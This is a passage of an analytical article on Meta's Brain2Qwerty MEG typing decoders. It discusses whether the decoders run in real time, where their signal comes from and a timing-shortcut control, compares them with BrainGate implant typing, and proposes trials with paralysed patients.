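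A video of text appearing next to a typing volunteer would not prove that the decoder was tested in real time, because an editor can add decoded text afterwards. An illustration caption in *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, an article about v1, describes a scan that "decodes brain activity into text in real-time", but the v1 team stated that its model did not operate in real time.

Accuracy could change in either direction once people see the decoder's output. Letters on a screen trigger visual responses and eye movements that were absent from the training data. People may also hesitate when they see a mistake. In v1, the gaps between key presses roughly doubled around typing errors, and the first two stages of the decoder got 65% of mistyped characters wrong, compared with 38% of correctly typed ones. But feedback also lets people learn what works. T18's typing improved noticeably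 over successive sessions. He was new to touch-typing, though, so some of the gain may have come from ordinary practice.

A live system also has to handle corrections, and it cannot discard sentences with many typing errors in advance. The v1 team told volunteers not to correct their mistakes and discarded sentences with more than ten typing errors, which made up less than 5% of the total.

### How to test the real-time claim

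Researchers could start without volunteers by replaying a stored recording at its original speed and giving the decoder only the signal up to each moment. This would show whether the decoder can work from past signal alone and how long it takes to respond. Meta has released the v2 code and BCBL has released the v1 recordings of Spanish sentences, so outsiders could train the decoder on those recordings and then try this test. A replay cannot show how a person would react to the decoded text.

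For a full online test, the team could bring the nine volunteers back on a new day and leave the decoder unchanged throughout the session. The volunteers would type sentences that nobody had typed during training. The decoder would receive only the continuous MEG signal, find the start and end of each sentence, and show the decoded text on the screen. The computer would still log the keystrokes, but only for scoring.

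The screen should stay blank for half of the sentences, chosen at random. Comparing the two halves would show how much seeing the text changes accuracy. The team could then decode the same recordings with the original offline method to measure how much accuracy the system loses by working live.

At the pace of the v2 recordings, 200 sentences would take each volunteer about 50 minutes. With 100 seven-word sentences in each half, the margin of error on one person's WER would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster. Nine one-hour sessions would cost 4,500 euros at BCBL's lower price, a tenth of the estimated cost of the original recordings.

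The results should include every sentence, even those the decoder missed entirely. They should also give the delay between the last key press and the text appearing, both for a typical sentence and for the slowest ones, because occasional long waits would make a conversation difficult but may not show up in an average.

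## Whether the result carries over to people who cannot type

All nine Brain2Qwerty v2 volunteers could type, and people who can type don't need a decoder, because a keyboard is faster, cheaper and more accurate. The system would be useful if it worked for people who can't move their fingers. Whether it would work for them depends on which brain activity the decoder uses and how much of that activity remains after paralysis.

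### Where the signal comes from

The Decoder reports that the v2 signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, and the v1 study gives more detailed evidence. Lévy and colleagues compared the average magnetic fields for left-hand and right-hand key presses and found the usual pattern for hand movements. They also used an algorithm to group similar vectors from inside v1's convolutional network. With two groups, the algorithm completely separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys, and with ten, the groups still followed the keyboard layout.

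In a healthy typist, however, a key press also produces sensation. The finger touches the key, the joints bend, and signals about both reach the brain within a few hundredths of a second. They arrive in a strip of cortex just behind the motor cortex. According to Mantegna and colleagues, MEG typically locates activity only to within 5 to 10 millimetres. The v1 classifiers were most accurate about 40 milliseconds after the key press, late enough for sensation to have contributed. A person with complete paralysis would not produce this part of the signal, because their fingers would not move.

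The v1 volunteers also saw a small black square in the centre of the screen, which turned by 10 degrees at every keystroke and helped them keep their eyes still. The turn was the same for every key, so it showed when a key was pressed but not which one. If v2 used such a square, the brain's response to it could have helped the decoder find the keystrokes. The decoder would not have this help with a paralysed person, who presses no keys to turn the square.

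### What the typing errors suggest

In their abstract, Lévy and colleagues write that decoding also involves "higher-level cognitive factors". Their evidence comes from typing errors, which made up 3.9% of keystrokes. The convolutional network, which received only the half-second of recording around each keystroke, got 71% of mistyped characters wrong, compared with 52% of correctly typed ones.

A decoder that used only finger movements could produce the same result, because only the intended letter counted as correct. If someone meant to type "l" and hit "k", a decoder that correctly identified the movement would output "k" and be marked wrong. In the body of the paper, the team itself offers the motor explanation that accuracy falls when people move imprecisely.

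The network output the intended letter for 29% of the mistyped characters, so the signal may contain some trace of what the person meant to type. But people often hit a key next to the right one, and the decoder often confuses neighbouring keys, so it would sometimes output the intended letter by chance.

One published example may be weaker evidence than it looks that v1 could detect what a person meant. A volunteer asked to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks") typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and v1 decoded the intended sentence perfectly. All ten errors are one key to the left of the correct key: "k" for "l", "u" for "i", "i" for "o", "y" for "u" and "o" for "p". The volunteer's right hand was probably one key too far to the left. If so, the fingers made almost the same movements as for the correct sentence, and the n-gram model could fix the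 remaining errors.

A better test would score every mistyped character twice, once against the pressed key and once against the intended one. If the decoder's output matched the pressed key much more often, the decoder would mainly be using movement. Outsiders could run this test on the public v1 recordings.

### Typing is different from silent thought

Every v2 volunteer typed on a keyboard, but some coverage suggests that the system reads thoughts. Live Science headlined an article about v1 *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, and *Text Without Typing* asks readers to imagine a device that reads their intentions "instead of a keyboard".

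The encoder learned to find the brain activity that accompanies a series of key presses. Someone who only thinks of a sentence does not send commands to the fingers to type it, so the encoder would have little to detect. The decoder may also use activity related to letters and words, but that activity comes from a sentence the person is deliberately typing. Neither version of Brain2Qwerty has been shown to detect a passing thought or a sentence someone has decided to keep private.

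Inner speech, or saying words silently to oneself, is a separate research problem with its own benchmark, *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026).

### Whether timing could explain the result

Typing rhythm is another possible source of information. Neighbouring windows in v1 shared about 70% of their signal, so a network could match the overlap and infer the time between key presses. If people type some letter combinations faster than others, that interval would be a clue to the letters.

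In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford repeated on v1 the test that had exposed such a shortcut in a decoder for heard words. They replaced the MEG recordings with synthetic signals, while keeping the way in which v1 cuts its windows around the keystrokes:

| Input | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on test data |
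|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Synthetic signals with the real timing | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Chance | 3.45% | 3.45% |

These figures are balanced accuracies, which weight each of v1's 29 possible outputs equally, so chance is 1 in 29. The equal weighting helps explain why 34.9% looks low next to v1's published error rates, because v1 could not decode the rare letters "k", "w" and "z" above chance.

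Accuracy on the test data was about 3 points above chance with timing alone and about 31 points above chance with real MEG. Timing therefore does not explain v1's result. But the control does not rule out every other source. If pressing different keys moved the head in slightly different ways, for example, the control would have removed that information along with the brain signal.

Neither the paper nor Meta's announcement reports such a test of v2. Jayalath and Parker Jones note that v2 does not use windows aligned to keystrokes, so it cannot use this shortcut. But v2 could still learn the typing rhythm once it has found the keystrokes, and its language model could use the length of the sentence.

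A comparable control for v2 would use an artificial recording with an identical pulse at every keystroke. The pulses would show when the volunteer pressed a key but not which key. Any accuracy above that of the language model alone would then come from the rhythm and length of the typing.

### The objection from the PNPL team

Mantegna and colleagues, the Oxford-led team behind the PNPL competition, call the Brain2Qwerty results interesting but see no clear way to extend typing-based decoding to patients who cannot move their fingers. They treat decoding typing and decoding speech as different problems.

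In the v1 paper, Lévy and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "not applicable to locked-in individuals", people who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They thought it might suit people with a neurodegenerative disease who can still move. For those who cannot, they proposed asking them to imagine typing, or building a decoder that works on new people without being trained on their data.

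Training the second version requires no keystroke times, which removes one obstacle to using it with people who cannot type. A paralysed person could provide a training example by hearing a sentence and attempting to type it, even if no key moved. Nobody has yet shown that the MEG signal from such an attempt is strong enough to decode.

The PNPL team's approach has a similar gap, because a patient needs to produce words rather than listen to them. Jayalath and Parker Jones, who are also on the competition team, write that extending such results to internally generated speech, such as imagined speech, is still a key step.

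### Typing with an implant

Two people with tetraplegia, or paralysis of the limbs and torso, have typed without moving their fingers. Jude and colleagues worked with these participants, T17 and T18, in the BrainGate2 clinical trial. One has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and the other has a spinal cord injury. Each had six 64-electrode arrays in the precentral gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains the motor cortex.

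The participants looked at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* explains that each letter corresponded to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). Ten fingers with three positions each give 30 movements. To type a letter, the participant attempted the matching movement. A neural network turned the brain activity into character probabilities, and a language model based on sequences of up to five characters produced the sentence.

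To calibrate the system, the participants attempted to type sentences shown on a screen, without seeing any decoded text. The displayed sentence served as the label, and a dictated sentence could do the same for MEG. Jude and colleagues needed as few as 30 of these sentences, but according to their session log, T17 had practiced 200 calibration sentences and T18 had practiced 100 before the decoder first ran, in addition to hundreds of single finger movements.

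One participant reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. That is 81% of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone, according to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026). The other participant reached 47 characters a minute. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the neurosurgeon Edward Chang, who was not involved, calls the device "dramatically faster than most earlier neural spellers".

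| | Typing implant | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | two with tetraplegia | nine healthy volunteers |
| Finger movements | attempted | real |
| Sensors | 384 electrodes in the cortex | probably 306 outside the head |
| Training sentences | as few as 30 | about 2,440 per person |
| Word error rate | 1.6% for the faster participant | 39% on average |
| Text shown during typing | yes | no published test |

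Both participants used the implant where they live, although it remains an investigational device. Implants that decode speech have achieved more. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, apparently Casey Harrell, who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours. The study reports that he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct. In formal tests, word accuracy was above 99%.

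### Why this does not settle the question for MEG

Jude and colleagues show that the motor cortex can still produce distinct activity for each attempted finger movement after paralysis. Without that activity, no sensor could decode the movements. The PNPL team's objection is therefore too broad if it covers all typing-based decoding. It still applies to MEG, because Jude and colleagues used an implant, which records a different signal.

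The implanted electrodes are 1.5 millimetres long and lie among the neurons. They measure voltage 30,000 times a second, and the software counts the spikes that nearby neurons produce when they fire. An MEG sensor sits outside the skull and can detect only the combined magnetic field of many thousands of neurons active together. Two finger movements may activate different neurons in the same few millimetres of cortex. An implanted electrode can distinguish these neurons, but the combined fields measured outside the head could be almost identical for both movements.

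The two decoders also use different frequencies. Jude and colleagues kept activity between 250 and 5,000 cycles per second, while the v1 team kept only 0.1 to 20. The slow activity that MEG decoders use might weaken when no movement follows, even if individual neurons keep firing in distinct patterns.

Slower typing could partly compensate for a weaker signal. At 110 characters a minute, an attempted keystroke takes about 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds in v1, so the brain activity for neighbouring letters would overlap less and the decoder would have more signal for each letter.

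### The scanner and wearable sensors

Even a decoder that worked for paralysed people would be hard to use with today's fixed scanners, especially for patients whose spasms or other involuntary movements make it difficult to keep their heads still.

Optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) are small sensors that measure magnetic fields by passing laser light through a vapour of atoms. They need no liquid helium, so researchers can mount them in a light helmet that moves with the head. They can also sit closer to the scalp, where the brain's field is stronger. Lévy and colleagues suggested that OPMs could make the method wearable. According to The Decoder, the v2 team also sees portable, room-temperature sensors as the path to clinical use.

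In Brain2Qwerty v2's tests, half the sensors gave nearly the full accuracy, which would be about 153 sensors if v2 used the 306-channel scanner. This result is plausible because many sensors in a dense helmet pick up overlapping signals, and those far from the motor cortex probably add little to decoding finger movements. The result suggests that a wearable helmet would not need hundreds of sensors. But removing channels from a conventional recording does not show how well wearable sensors (OPMs) would work, since they have different noise and move with the head through any remaining background field.

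There is some evidence that OPMs can detect imagined movement. In *A reliable and reproducible real-time access to sensorimotor rhythm*, Fedosov, Medvedeva and colleagues (2025) tested the sensors while people moved or imagined moving. A small number of sensors reliably picked up the sensorimotor rhythm, a regular pattern of activity over the motor areas that changes during both real and imagined movement. In the preprint, *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers furnishes a reliable real-time access* (2024), the team describes the signals as highly informative "under optimal recording conditions".

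A patient could use this rhythm as a simple switch. Typing requires much more detail, because the decoder has to distinguish about 30 movements, many of them by neighbouring fingers.

### A trial with patients

In a cheap first experiment, healthy volunteers could type normally in some trials and attempt to type with their hands held still in others, while electrodes on the forearm checked for muscle activity. If accuracy fell sharply in the still trials, the decoder would probably have been relying on the movement itself or the sensation of it. The experiment could not replace a trial with patients, because healthy people have to hold back a movement they could make.

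The trial should recruit people who cannot move their fingers but can use another method, such as eye movements, to confirm what they meant. It should analyse different conditions separately, because success in one group would not guarantee success in another. A spinal cord injury cuts the motor cortex's connection to the hand but leaves the cortex in place, whereas ALS also destroys neurons in the motor cortex, and a stroke may destroy part of it.

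Each patient would hear a sentence, wait briefly and then attempt to type it. Researchers would start with a decoder trained on healthy typists and test it before adding any of the patient's data. They would then retrain it with 30 sentences, then one hour, then several hours of that patient's recordings, always testing it on sentences that were in none of the training data.

Attempted typing would take longer than real typing. At the speeds of the two implant users, a 38-character sentence would take about 21 or 49 seconds. With another 7 seconds for listening and the pause, ten hours would produce roughly 1,300 or 640 sentences, compared with 2,440 from a v2 volunteer. Many patients could not tolerate ten hours in a scanner, so the results after 30 sentences and one hour would matter most.

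The trial would need controls to show that correct words came from the attempt to type:

| Condition | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The person hears a sentence and attempts to type it | the method may work after paralysis, if the scores below are low |
| The person hears a sentence and remembers it without attempting to type | the decoder is using hearing or memory |
| Researchers pair each sentence with the recording of another | the language model is guessing well |

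Researchers should also record muscle activity throughout, because a patient with slight remaining movement might do much better than one with none. If decoding worked on the dictated sentences, participants could then answer questions in their own words and confirm the decoded text afterwards.

Participants should also type the same kind of sentences with their usual communication device, for comparison. Daniel Rubin, senior author on the typing implant study, told Mass General Brigham that eye-tracking systems "take far too long for many users". An MEG system would have to produce more correct words per minute than those systems to justify its much greater size and cost.

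Two groups could provide especially clear evidence. People in the early stages of ALS could type sentences while they still can, then repeat the task as they lose movement. This would show whether a decoder trained early continues to work. People about to receive a typing implant could have MEG recordings before surgery, since metal in the implant could disturb the scanner afterwards. If MEG failed to decode a person's attempted typing but the implant later decoded it well, the problem would probably be recording from outside the head.
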